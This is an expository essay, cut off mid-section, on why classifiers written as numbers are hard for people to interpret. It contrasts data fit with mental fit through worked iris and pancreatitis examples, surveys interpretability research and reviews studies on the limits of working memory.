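# Data fit and mental fit: why probability tables, hyperplane weights and non-linear surfaces are hard for people to interpret

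## Classifiers and the forms in which they are written

A classifier is a procedure that assigns each new case to one of several classes fixed in advance. Examples include machines that sort letters by postcode, lenders who grade applicants for credit, and doctors who make a preliminary diagnosis while they wait for the definitive test. These examples come from *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification* (Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor, 1994), which compared about twenty ways of building classifiers.

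A classifier can be judged on its *data fit* and its *mental fit*, terms that Cao Feng and Donald Michie introduced in a chapter of the same book. Data fit is how well the classifier's predictions agree with the true classes, especially on new cases. Mental fit is how well a person can understand the classifier as written and work it out in their head. A classifier can have excellent data fit but almost no mental fit, and those that do usually consist of numbers.

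### Attributes, training cases and accuracy

An attribute is one measured property of a case. In a widely used iris data set, the cases are 150 flowers, the attributes are the length and width of the petals and sepals, and the classes are the varieties Setosa, Versicolor and Virginica. A learning program takes training cases, whose classes are known, and looks for a pattern that links the attributes to the class. The accuracy of the resulting classifier is the proportion of test cases, which played no part in the learning, that it classifies correctly.

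Separating training cases from test cases matters because a program can fit its training cases perfectly and still do badly on new ones. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) defines a classifier h as a function that maps an input x to a label, and its risk as the probability that h(x) differs from the true label y for a randomly drawn case. Nobody can observe the risk directly, but the error rate on test cases is an unbiased estimate of it. The error rate on training cases is usually too low, because the program chose the classifier to do well on those cases.

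Michie and colleagues show a simple classifier for the irises that uses only the petals. If the petal is shorter than 2.65 cm, the flower is Setosa. If it is longer than 4.95 cm, the flower is Virginica. For lengths in between, the flower is Versicolor if the petal is less than 1.65 cm wide and Virginica if it is wider. These rules misclassify three of the 150 flowers, but the same flowers were used for training, so the error rate may be higher on new ones. They then quote a shorter version from other researchers: Setosa if the length is under 2.65, Virginica if the length is over 4.95 or the width over 1.65, otherwise Versicolor. Applied in that order, the shorter rules classify every possible flower the same way, and some readers will prefer them simply because they are shorter.

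### Dimension, hyperplane and normal

On a plot with petal length on the horizontal axis and petal width on the vertical axis, each flower is a point. Each attribute adds one axis, and the number of axes is the dimension, here two. The Versicolor flowers form a cloud near the middle of the plot, the Virginica flowers form another above it and to the right, and a straight line sloping down from left to right can separate most of one cloud from most of the other.

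In round numbers, such a line might be length + 3 × width = 10. A flower with a petal 4 cm long and 1 cm wide has a total of 7, which is under 10, so it lies on the Versicolor side. One with a petal 6 cm long and 2 cm wide has a total of 12, so it lies on the Virginica side.

The multipliers 1 and 3 are the weights, and together they form the *normal*, or weight vector. Drawn as an arrow, the normal goes one step right for every three steps up. It meets the line at a right angle and points towards Virginica. Moving along the arrow raises the total more than moving the same distance in any other direction. Moving parallel to the line, three steps right and one step down, leaves the total unchanged because it adds 3 and subtracts 3. The threshold does not affect the line's direction, so raising it from 10 to 12 moves the line towards the Virginica cloud without turning it.

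With three attributes, the points lie in three-dimensional space and the boundary is a flat plane. With four or more, the space can't be drawn, but the classifier still multiplies each attribute by its weight, adds the results, and compares the total with the threshold. The iris data have four attributes when the sepal measurements are included again. A flat boundary in any number of dimensions is called a *hyperplane*, and it always has one dimension fewer than the space it divides.

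### One classifier in four forms

Doctors diagnose acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, when a patient has at least two of three features: the characteristic pain in the upper abdomen (A), a blood level of the enzyme lipase or amylase at least three times the upper limit of normal (B), and typical findings on a scan (C). The 2026 review *Acute pancreatitis* describes these as the internationally accepted criteria and traces them to a 2012 classification. Here the criteria settle the diagnosis. In most applications, a later event, an independent expert or some other source determines the true class, and "at least two of three" would be a guess that could be wrong.

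Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for A, B and C. Three yes/no attributes allow eight different cases, so a complete **table** has eight rows:

| A | B | C | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | negative |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | positive |

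Reading the table takes no arithmetic. A patient with pain and raised enzymes but a clear scan is case (1, 1, 0) in the seventh row, where the answer is positive. A patient with only pain is case (1, 0, 0) in the fifth row, where the answer is negative. A patient with all three signs is in the last row, where the answer is positive.

As a **hyperplane**, the classifier has weights (1, 1, 1) and threshold 1.5, so a case is positive if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5. The patient with pain and raised enzymes scores 2, the patient with only pain scores 1, and the patient with all three signs scores 3. The eight possible cases are the corners of a cube. The normal vector points from the corner where every answer is no to the corner where every answer is yes, and the flat boundary passes through the centre of the cube, with four corners on each side.

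As a **non-linear formula**, in which attributes multiply one another, the classifier is

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃ > 0.5.

For (1, 1, 0), the first product is 1 and the others are 0, so the total is 1 and the prediction is positive. For (1, 0, 0), every product contains a zero, so the total is 0. For (1, 1, 1), the three pairs add up to 3 and the last term subtracts 2, so the total is again 1. The formula looks arbitrary until one knows where it comes from. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ were the probabilities of three independent events, the left-hand side would be the probability that at least two of them happen, and the last term would correct for counting the case where all three happen three times. This correction never changes a prediction for the eight yes/no cases, because it affects only (1, 1, 1), which would score 3 without it instead of 1, and both scores are above 0.5. A reader who sees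 only the formula has to work this out, and might reasonably assume that the last term matters to the predictions because it has a 2 in front of it.

Written as **rules**, the classifier is "A and B, or A and C, or B and C", and a case is positive if it satisfies at least one of these pairs. The case (1, 1, 0) is positive because it satisfies "A and B", and (1, 1, 1) is positive because it satisfies all three pairs. The case (1, 0, 0) satisfies none, so it is negative.

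### What stays the same and what changes

The four forms give the same answer in all eight cases, so they agree on any list of patients. If the table misclassifies twelve patients in a test set, the hyperplane misclassifies the same twelve. Data fit is therefore a property of the function, meaning the pairing of cases with answers, and writing the function in another form does not change it.

Theorists make the same distinction. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) call the function a "concept" and any string of symbols that stands for it a "representation". Dziugaite and colleagues build their theory on representations instead of functions so that one representation of a classifier can count as interpretable while another does not. They point out that two different sets of weights may represent the same classifier. In the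 pancreatitis example, weights of (3, 4, 5) with a threshold of 6 also pick out "at least two of three", because no single weight reaches 6 and every pair exceeds it. Someone reading those weights would conclude that the scan counts for much more than the pain, although the two count equally in the function.

The agreement between the weights and the formula depends on the attributes being yes or no. If the attributes could take any value between 0 and 1, a case might be (0.72, 0.72, 0). The weights would give 1.44, just under their threshold, while the formula would give about 0.52, just over its own. The flat boundary and the curved one separate the corners of the cube in the same way but differ between the corners, so for graded attributes they would be different classifiers with different data fits.

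Mental fit, unlike data fit, can change when the same classifier is written in a different form, even if both forms are rules. Audemard and colleagues take a toy problem, telling common hollyhocks from other flowers by four yes/no attributes, and write the classifier as and/or clauses, a decision list, a tree, a forest of trees and a small neural network. The and/or version and the decision list classify the same five of the sixteen possible plants as hollyhocks, but attributes appear fourteen times in the four and/or clauses and only five times in the decision list. The decision list is a series of rules to try in order. If the foliage is deciduous and the leaves are heart-shaped, the plant is a hollyhock. Otherwise, if the foliage is not deciduous, it is not a hollyhock. Otherwise, if it has large flowers and a light green stem, it is a hollyhock. Any remaining plant is not.

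The pancreatitis criteria can also be written as the sentence "at least two of the three" instead of as a rule. Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas*, treat "at least k of these" as a basic building block, motivated by medical checklists. Their example, "at least three of five", takes one line with this building block. In plain and/or clauses, the encoding they used needs 13 clauses with 29 mentions of variables, and a decision tree trained on the same cases has 19 branching points. The tree is large because each branching point tests only one attribute and the tree keeps no running count, so every order in which the yeses and noes can arrive needs its own branch. Five branching points are enough for two of three, but the gap widens quickly as attributes are added and is far larger with nine.

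### The reader's share

A representation makes some information explicit and other information potentially hard to recover, so it suits some questions better than others. The vision scientist Marr illustrated this in 1982 with the number thirty-seven, which is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two. Binary does the reverse, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult.

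The most useful form of the pancreatitis criteria also depends on the question. The table is the quickest way to look up one patient. The weights (1, 1, 1) are best for seeing that the three signs count equally, which the table shows only if one compares rows. The rules show directly when a doctor may stop testing, because "A and B" means that pain and raised enzymes are enough for a diagnosis, whatever the scan shows. The 2026 review *Critical Care Management of Severe Acute Pancreatitis* likewise advises that an early scan is unnecessary once the symptoms and blood tests have established the diagnosis.

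*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Two representations are *informationally* equivalent if everything in one can be inferred from the other, and *computationally* equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. For yes/no cases, the four forms are only informationally equivalent. Larkin and Simon also argued that ease depends on the reader's skills. Serbian and Croatian are nearly the same spoken language, but by their account, readers used to the Cyrillic alphabet and readers used to the Roman one had great difficulty reading each other's newspapers. A chess expert sees an open file, a clear column of squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees some empty squares. Mental fit therefore depends on both the representation and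 its reader, so a claim that some form of classifier "is interpretable" is incomplete unless it names the audience.

A classifier that a computer can analyse efficiently may still be hard for a person to understand. Audemard and colleagues listed nine kinds of question a user might ask about a classifier, such as which attributes are irrelevant to a class. They proved that a computer can answer all nine efficiently from a decision tree. If P differs from NP, as computer scientists generally assume (roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check), it can answer none of them efficiently from and/or clauses, decision lists, forests or neural networks. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues judged their decision tree for "at least three of five", which has 19 branching points, to be deep and hard for a person to interpret.

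A concept that a simple hyperplane can define is not always simple for people to learn. Psychologists have studied groupings of eight objects with three two-valued attributes since the work of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, which *Comparing methods of category learning* (Morgan and Johansen, 2020) reviews. Learners saw the objects one by one, guessed the class and heard whether they were right. There are six basic ways to split the eight objects into two equal classes, and two-of-three is one of them. In the classic results, it was harder to learn than an "exclusive or" grouping, which might put white squares and black triangles in one class and black squares and white triangles in the other. No hyperplane over those attributes can separate the exclusive-or classes, while two-of-three needs only three equal weights. Morgan and Johansen note that which of the two groupings is harder depends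 on the instructions and the objects. They also found that the classic objects were unusually well suited to compact verbal rules, which may be part of why exclusive-or was easier.

Short rules can also be hard to understand. *BoolXLLM* (Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang, 2026) gives a rule from a bank's marketing data which predicts that a customer will take up an offer if any of three conditions holds: "duration > 393", "nr.employed <= 5076" or "month = mar". A reader given the three values can apply the rule in a few seconds. But a reader who doesn't know what the bank recorded under "nr.employed", or why March should matter, could apply it without learning anything about the customers.

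## The distinction between data fit and mental fit

In *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984), the statistician Leo Breiman and his co-authors give two purposes for a classifier derived from data. It should predict the classes of future cases as accurately as possible and help people understand how the attributes relate to the class. Feng and Michie started from this book in their chapter on how programs learn rules and trees from examples.

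A statistician can work towards understanding without reading the classifier, for example by plotting the data or testing whether an attribute makes any difference. Feng and Michie wanted people to be able to read the classifier itself, as an explicit concept written in symbols that are "meaningful to humans and evaluable in the head". They considered this mental fit as important as a good fit to the data, and wrote that a classifier without it would not ordinarily be acceptable in machine learning, however accurate. They admitted that their own book fell short of this standard, because StatLog, the project it reports on, which compared the twenty or so methods, had sometimes used rule-learning programs for prediction alone.

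Their definition favours rules because it requires "symbolic form". They explained that the need for transparency gives machine learning a bias towards "and", "or" and "if-then" over arithmetic. If only logical symbols count, a list of weights fails by definition, whatever experiments show. Yet the pancreatitis criteria meet the rest of the definition when written as a hyperplane, since the three signs mean something to a doctor and anyone can add up three ones and compare the sum with 1.5. A fairer standard is whether a representation is "meaningful" and "evaluable in the head", which leaves the superiority of rules as a claim that needs evidence.

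### The soybean rules

Feng and Michie's main example is a 1980 study by Michalski and Chilausky, whose program AQ11 learned to diagnose soybean diseases. It learned from 290 records, each with the values of 35 attributes and a confirmed diagnosis of one of 15 diseases. Put into English, one of the learned rules is to diagnose charcoal rot if the leaves are not malformed, the stem is abnormal and the internal discoloration is black. On about 340 new cases, the learned rules were markedly more accurate than the best rules soybean experts were using. The plant pathologist on the project eventually replaced his own reference rules with the program's.

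Feng and Michie explain this kind of learning with a toy problem, recognising mammals from nine attributes. The program picks one mammal and turns its whole description into a rule with nine conditions: hair, lungs, no tail, able to fly, live young, legs, warm blood, a carnivorous diet and nocturnal habits. Probably only bats satisfy all nine. The program then tries dropping one condition at a time, then two, then three, and rejects any shortened rule that also covers an animal of another class. The shortest remaining rule is that an animal with hair is a mammal. This rule doesn't cover whales, so the program starts again from a hairless mammal and finds, among other rules, that a warm-blooded animal with no skin covering is a mammal. The two rules joined by "or" cover all mammals.

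This search protects the data fit by discarding rules that also match other animals, and it helps the mental fit by keeping the shortest rules. Shortness also helps the mental fit of the charcoal rot rule, which mentions only three attributes. A complete table of all 35 attributes would need more than 34 billion rows even if each attribute had only two values.

The soybean case doesn't test understanding, though, because Feng and Michie report no measurement of how well the pathologist, or anyone else, could apply or explain the rules. He was a single expert who had taken part in the project, and the new rules' greater accuracy was reason enough to adopt them. The study also compared one group of rules with another, so it can't show that he would have understood a list of weights any less well.

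### KARDIO

Their other main case is KARDIO, a system for interpreting electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity), which Bratko, Mozetič and Lavrač described in a 1989 book. All its cases came from a logical model of the heart and the electrocardiograph, not from patients. A learning program derived the rules from those cases, and people wrote none of the rules except their most basic descriptive terms. Feng and Michie put the accuracy of commercial statistical systems at 80 to 90% and ranked KARDIO higher, reasoning that it could err only if the heart model had flaws, and nobody had yet found any.

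For them, the important difference was that KARDIO could back its decisions with insight into causes, while the statistical systems could not. They attributed this to how KARDIO was built, so it is weak evidence for rules as a notation. KARDIO differed from its competitors both in how it stated its knowledge and in where that knowledge came from, and a model of the heart would supply causes to almost any classifier built on it. Here too, Feng and Michie report no test in which doctors read the rules and then had to use them.

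They acknowledged that before a learning program can run unaided, people may spend months or years shaping the overall logic, developing attributes and definitions, and collecting cases. A rule about "internal discoloration" is readable partly because someone chose an attribute that plant pathologists already used.

### Numbers as a language for results

In a later chapter of the same book, the computer scientist Claude Sammut distinguished the observation language, which describes the cases, from the hypothesis language, which describes what a program has learned. One can be much easier to read than the other. In one of his examples, a neural network learns to steer a vehicle using images from an onboard camera. Anyone can look at the images, but what the network has learned about steering is stored as a matrix of weights. Sammut concluded that people can't easily inspect the results when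 the hypothesis language is an array of real numbers. Researchers had tried to extract meaning from networks, but he judged that people could still learn little about the data from them.

Sammut did not think the alternatives were always readable either. Some programs store examples and give each new case the class of the most similar one. A few examples can explain an idea well, but he warned that a very large set swamps the reader with detail and fails to bring out the important features of a class. He also questioned the assumption that people store concepts as rules, on which the case for rules partly depends. The psychologists Bruner, Goodnow and Austin had described a category as a rule for grouping things, but later psychologists doubted that people store concepts this way, and Sammut wrote that there was still no good theory of how they do store them. If those doubts are right, a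 classifier made of rules may not match anything in the reader's mind.

According to the book's concluding chapter, most statistical methods can at least show which attributes matter. This partly meets Breiman's aim of understanding, even when nobody could work out the classifier's answer in their head.

### Prototypes and the limit of seven

Later writers on rule learning cite Van den Eijkel's chapter *Rule Induction* (1999) for the view that learned rules offer good mental fit to decision-making problems. This view treats mental fit as a strength of one family of methods. The statisticians Ursula Sondhauss and Claus Weihs wanted a standard they could apply to any classifier.

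In *Business phase classification and prediction*, Sondhauss and Weihs (2000) compared methods for assigning periods of the German economy to phases of the business cycle using 13 economic variables. They noted that comparisons often use accuracy alone because it is the easiest to measure. No accepted general definition of interpretability existed, and they did not think one was really needed. They proposed standardising the typical ways people interpret classifiers and rating the methods on whichever of these suited the problem and the audience.

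A year later, they tried a more general criterion in *Combining Mental Fit and Data Fit for Classification Rule Selection* (Sondhauss and Weihs, 2001), a report that became a book chapter in 2003. Every classifier divides the attribute space into regions, one for each class, and Sondhauss and Weihs call this division a partition. They define a partition as interpretable if it is both comprehensible and reliable. They introduce prototypes to make the partition more comprehensible, and measure data fit by the prototypes' reliability.

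Suppose the prototype for Versicolor irises is a flower with a petal 4.3 cm long and 1.3 cm wide. A botanist can picture that flower much more easily than a boundary. The simplest measure of the prototype's reliability is the share of new flowers in its region that are Versicolor. If 50 new flowers fall there and 47 are Versicolor, the prototype is 94% reliable. If only 30 are, the prototype is just as easy to picture, but the botanist would be wrong to rely on it.

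Garczarek (2002) calls this share the local correctness rate in *Classification Rules in Standardized Partition Spaces*, a thesis that lists reports by Sondhauss and Weihs among the preprints of its results. One of her examples shows why readable numbers also need checking. She generated artificial cases from three overlapping classes and tested two classifiers on 27 of them. A neural network was right in 100%, 67% and 83% of its assignments to the three classes, the same as the best possible classifier on those cases. A standard statistical method was right in 90%, 50% and 77%. But when Garczarek converted the network's outputs into probabilities with a common formula, they bunched near one third for each class, so the better classifier looked less certain than the worse one. She corrected this by rescaling each classifier's outputs until its average confidence in a class matched how often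 its assignments to that class were correct.

*Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations* (Bibal and Frénay, 2016) reports that Weihs and Sondhauss also allowed at most seven dimensions, a figure that goes back to the psychologist George Miller's work on how many things a person can handle at once. A classifier that used all 13 of the economic variables would exceed this limit. Garczarek wrote that above three dimensions, the flexible boundaries that some methods produce are typically "beyond human imagination". Her lower limit concerns a different ability, since a person may be able to reason about five attributes without being able to picture a surface in five-dimensional space.

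Bibal and Frénay take a practical procedure from the same work. An analyst first chooses the form that a particular group of users understands best (mental fit), then looks for the most accurate classifier of that form (data fit).

### Rüping's heuristics

Rüping (2006), in *Learning Interpretable Models*, another Dortmund thesis, shows that the two fits are separate with the sentence "rhinoceroses can fly". Everyone understands the claim and can reason about its consequences for aircraft safety, but hardly anyone believes it. Rüping distinguishes understanding a model from understanding why it is true and from understanding how a program arrived at it. As Bibal and Frénay point out, he still counts accuracy as part of interpretability, because otherwise a trivial statement with no connection to the data would score very well. He also includes efficiency, meaning the time the user has, since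 a person with unlimited time might understand anything. His term "understandability" is closest to mental fit.

Rüping thought interpretability was too subjective to define formally, but he collected some heuristics that seemed to work in practice. One is to use few attributes and parameters, on the assumption that people must keep each one in mind separately. But he noted that a doctor can group many symptoms under the name of one disease and reason with that name. Shorter models are not always more convincing either. Rüping cites a 1996 report by Bratko in which experts called short decision trees "unnatural" and complained that they did not "tell enough", although the trees were significantly more accurate than the experts.

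Another heuristic is to split a problem into parts that a person can consider one at a time, even if the parts are not fully independent. Rüping's example is naive Bayes, which treats attributes as independent of one another within a class. It sorts texts by topic quite well, although the words in a text depend on one another.

He also advised using real examples and basic attributes instead of formal models and constructed quantities. Experts can often say a lot about a single case because they know things about it that nobody recorded. They can reason about blood pressure and about heart rate, but 0.5 × blood pressure − 1.2 × heart rate may mean nothing to them. Distance divided by time is also a constructed quantity, but it causes no trouble because everyone knows it as speed. Using basic attributes can conflict with the preference for few attributes, since merging blood pressure and heart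 rate into one score reduces the number of attributes but produces a less meaningful one. Rüping and Sammut differ less on examples than it might seem, because Rüping has in mind a few well-chosen cases and Sammut was worried about thousands.

The last heuristic is familiarity, which Rüping thought people greatly underestimated. Users who have worked with one method for years know its weaknesses and can spot an odd result. If they switch to a method that is more accurate on paper, they may no longer be able to apply their own knowledge, and that loss may outweigh what they gain from the new method.

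### Measuring mental fit by counting

Researchers can turn such advice into a measurement mainly by counting something in the classifier or by asking or testing people. Rüping's counts include the nodes in a tree, its depth, and the number of rules, attributes and prototypes. He also lists more abstract quantities, such as the minimum description length, which scores a model by how briefly it can be encoded.

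A count is easy to make and repeat, but we need evidence that it tracks understanding. Rüping found some in a 1999 study by Morik and Mühlenbrock of children's answers to questions such as where the sun goes at night. They wrote the children's explanations as logical rules and found that the formal complexity of an explanation was related to how often children gave it. This is encouraging, but coming up with an explanation is a different task from reading a classifier that a program has produced.

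Rüping's main objection was that most counts apply to only one kind of model. The depth of a tree, for example, is not comparable with the size of a weight vector. The counts that apply to every model, such as the number of attributes, are too coarse to help much in choosing between a tree and a hyperplane. Small models are also hard to find. No efficient general method is known for selecting the fewest attributes that still separate the classes, or for finding the smallest set of rules that covers the examples.

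A count also depends on the form in which the criteria are written. The pancreatitis criteria take eight rows as a table, five branching points as a tree, and a single condition as "at least two of the three". These counts do not show whether five branching points are harder for a reader than eight rows.

Bibal and Frénay describe Backhaus and Seiffert's attempt at a common scale. It gives a method one point if it can select attributes, one if it can supply typical cases of each class, and one if its parameters directly contain information about the boundary. Support vector machines, which define their boundary using selected training cases, score one out of three. The scale can rank different kinds of model, but it gives every support vector machine the same score, however many attributes it uses.

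### Measuring mental fit with people

Because interpretability is so informal an idea, Rüping considered a survey of human experts the most promising way to measure it, but he judged surveys impractical for several reasons. Experts are scarce and their time is expensive, so samples are small. Often there is only one expert, who has worked with the data analysts from the beginning and whose verdict may reflect how pleasant the collaboration was. The soybean pathologist fits this description closely. Asking people whether they understand a model isn't enough either, because they may say yes when they have misread it. A model may also seem clearer to an expert just because it agrees with what they already believe, which is a particular problem where experts belong to rival schools.

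Some of these objections apply only to opinion surveys. Bibal and Frénay describe one by Allahyari and Lavesson in which users said which of two models was more understandable. Huysmans and colleagues instead had users answer questions from trees, tables and written rules, and recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. A wrong answer reveals a misunderstanding that an opinion survey would miss. Testing users doesn't remove the problem of prior belief, though, since a user who already knows the subject may guess the right answer without reading the model.

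Bibal and Frénay connect the two ways of measuring to a distinction between models and representations. Counts compare models as mathematical objects, while users judge the representations they are shown. They suggest that we may only be able to compare the interpretability of representations, or even of particular ways of displaying them, and not of models. The pancreatitis counts support this suggestion, because the number of branching points is a property of the tree, not of the function it represents. Counting them therefore already measures a representation, though without involving a reader.

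Counts have the practical advantage that a learning program can use them. It can search for a classifier with few errors and few nodes, but it can't interview a user about each of the thousands of candidates it tries. This approach depends on how well the counts reflect what users find easy to understand. Pazzani wrote in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to comprehend, and Bibal and Frénay report that Huysmans and colleagues found this was still the case in 2011. In 2016, Bibal and Frénay wrote that the question of whether such heuristics reflect users' understanding had almost no answer.

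They also separated interpretability from several properties that depend on it. A doctor may find a tree with three nodes clear but still reject it as too simple. A model is justifiable if an expert can confirm that it agrees with existing knowledge, which requires understanding the model first. The pathologist's decision to adopt the soybean rules was a sign of acceptance, so it is only indirect evidence of mental fit.

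### Whether mental fit is one property

Even without acceptance and justifiability, Feng and Michie's phrase contains two requirements, and a classifier can meet one without the other. The bank's rule about "nr.employed" is easy to evaluate but means little to an outsider. Sammut's chapter gives an example of the opposite case, based on a method that Michie and Chambers devised in 1968. A controller must balance a pole on a cart, given the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The method divides the possible combinations into 162 boxes and stores "push left" or "push right" for each. Anyone can look up an entry, and each one makes sense to anyone who has balanced a broom on their hand, but hardly anyone could remember all 162 or describe the strategy they add up to.

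Recent definitions of interpretability make similar distinctions. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* defines it both as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision and as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. Billa and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, object that researchers often treat interpretability as a single property, and they distinguish three. A model is simulatable if a person can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output. It is decomposable if a person can understand its parts separately, and algorithmically transparent if people can examine the mathematical process from input to output. A model that adds up one curve for each attribute can be decomposable even if the whole calculation is too long to do mentally, because a reader can study each curve alone.

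The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) draws a similar distinction between fathomable models, which a person can contemplate all at once, and intelligible models, whose components a person can change in a targeted way. The pole balancer is intelligible but not fathomable, because an engineer can reverse the push in any one of its 162 boxes and know exactly what has changed, but cannot contemplate the whole model at once.

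The definitions differ most on whether interpretability depends on what a model's terms mean. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand a model's structure and inner workings, regardless of the data or any knowledge of the field. By this definition, the soybean rules would be just as interpretable if "attribute 17" replaced "internal discoloration". For Feng and Michie, the change would ruin the rules, because a pathologist could still follow them but would no longer recognise a disease in them. The physics definition suits someone who wants to check how a model calculates, but it omits the recognisable descriptions of disease that made the soybean rules worth adopting.

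*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes a more exact test that includes the reader. The test compares two routes to an answer. For example, an object might have two recorded attributes, both 0. In the first route, the model uses them to predict whether a number is even, and someone translates its output into words. In the second, a person translates the two zeros into "not one" and "not red", then works out the answer unaided. If both routes lead to the same answer for every possible input, the model's reasoning corresponds to the person's. The translation can use any words as long as different values get different words. Translating both 0 and 1 as "one" would break the correspondence. Agreement can also be partial, so interpretability becomes a matter of degree.

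Checking every input this way is intractable for all but small problems. A person can also predict a classifier's answers without a correct idea of how its attributes matter. For example, the misleading weights (3, 4, 5) for the pancreatitis criteria pass the test, because a person who adds correctly will agree with the model in all eight cases.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) expresses the distinction as a constrained optimisation problem. Ordinary learning looks for the parameters θ that minimise the error L(f(z; θ), y), where z is the input, y is the true answer and f is the model. This error measures data fit. Interpretable learning minimises the same error but adds mental fit as a condition: f must be "interpretable" for h, whoever has to understand the model. The paper calls it an open question what formal conditions would make a model interpretable, and aims to derive them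 from first principles. Sondhauss and Weihs (2000) saw no real need for a single definition and would have let the condition vary with the task.

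## How many variables a person can hold in mind

The limit of seven that Weihs and Sondhauss set on a model's dimensions goes back to a lecture by George Miller, published as *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). The paper reviews experiments on two abilities, recognising a stimulus presented on its own and repeating a list from memory. Reading a model is different from both, and Miller thought it was a mistake to treat even these two as the same ability.

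### Miller's two sevens

In the recognition experiments, people had to identify a single stimulus with nothing to compare it to. Pollack assigned numbers to tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second and asked listeners to identify each tone by its number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they made frequent mistakes. Miller expressed such results in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, and each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. However many tones Pollack used, his listeners' answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, enough to distinguish about six tones. Other experimenters found limits of about five levels for loudness, four for saltiness and 10 to 15 for the position of a pointer on a line.

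Those figures concern one attribute at a time. Pollack and Ficks varied six attributes of a sound, each with five possible values, which gave 15,625 different sounds. Listeners rated each sound on all six attributes, and their ratings conveyed 7.2 bits of information, enough to identify about 150 sounds. That is far more than the six they could identify by a single attribute, but it is only 1.2 bits per attribute, little more than the one bit needed to tell high from low. Miller concluded that adding attributes raises the total information but makes people less accurate about each one. He suspected that people could handle only about ten attributes in this way, but said he had no objective evidence for this.

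Memory for lists, by contrast, is limited mainly by the number of items, however much information each carries. Hayes read lists aloud at one item per second, and people repeated back about nine binary digits and about five one-syllable words. If memory held a fixed amount of information, a person who can repeat seven decimal digits (23 bits, at about 3.3 bits each) could repeat only two or three words drawn from a list of a thousand (about 10 bits each). Miller therefore called it "a fundamental mistake" to explain both sevens by a single process. His paper gives little support to a ceiling of seven attributes for a classifier, because one seven is the number of levels people can tell apart on a single attribute and the other is the number of items they can recall after the list has gone.

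### Chunks and the later estimate of four

Miller called the items in memory *chunks*. A beginner in radiotelegraphy hears every dot and dash as a separate chunk. With practice, the operator hears letters, then words, then phrases as chunks, and can remember a longer message even though the number of chunks has hardly changed.

Sidney Smith tested this by teaching 20 people to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101, for example, became 5. Before the training, they could repeat nine binary digits or seven digits in base eight. He then split them into four teams of five, and each team spent five to ten minutes learning to rename groups of a different size. Every scheme let people repeat more binary digits, but the gain was smaller than Smith and Miller had expected. They reasoned that people who were still translating one group missed part of the next. Smith then drilled himself for much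 longer, and by renaming pairs he could repeat 24 binary digits as 12 chunks. Grouping therefore helps most when the translation has become almost automatic.

The usual estimate has since fallen. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) argued that the real limit is three to five chunks, with an average of about four. Ordinary list tests give higher figures because people can silently rehearse some items and group others, so Cowan looked for experiments in which they could do neither. In one by Luck and Vogel, people saw one to 12 coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then a blank screen, then a second display in which one square might have changed colour. They were almost perfect at spotting a change among up to three squares, slightly worse with four, and much worse with more.

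Luck and Vogel also used bars that could differ in size, orientation, colour and whether they had a gap in the middle. People remembered all four features of each bar as easily as one. Cowan points out that the limit applied to whole objects, not to their features. This complicates applying the number four to attributes, because four attributes that belong together may take up only one place in memory.

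Cowan defines a chunk as a group of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker ones to other chunks in use. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are 12 items to someone who sees no pattern, but four to someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Rüping's doctor, who reasons with the name of a disease instead of its symptoms, relies on such chunks. A specialist who has seen a hundred cases of pancreatitis can hold upper abdominal pain, vomiting and a high lipase level in memory as one item, while a first-year student has to hold each finding separately and has less room for the patient's age and kidney function.

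In Cowan's account, a chunk already in long-term memory can be any size, but a new chunk can join only about four parts, because the person must attend to all of them at once. Unless readers already associate the attributes of an unfamiliar hyperplane with one another, they have no familiar unit that combines its 20 weights, and calling the weights "the weight vector" does not create one.

The reader must also remember which weight belongs to which attribute. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of varying length and tested them on one word from each list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list and very rarely by choosing one they hadn't seen. Longer lists weakened people's memory for where each word belonged, but not for the words themselves. Oberauer's experiments used words,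 but someone recalling a classifier's weights might similarly remember that one was 4.2 and attach it to the wrong attribute.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the limit. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two theories. In the "slots" theory, people store about four items precisely and guess the rest. In the "resource" theory, they can store any number of items, but each addition makes all of them less precise. The slots theory suggests that a reader's memory for a model would fail once the model passed a particular size, while the resource theory suggests that it would worsen gradually, with no obvious place to set a maximum.

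### Variables that interact

Understanding how four variables affect one another is different from remembering four facts. Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested this kind of understanding in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

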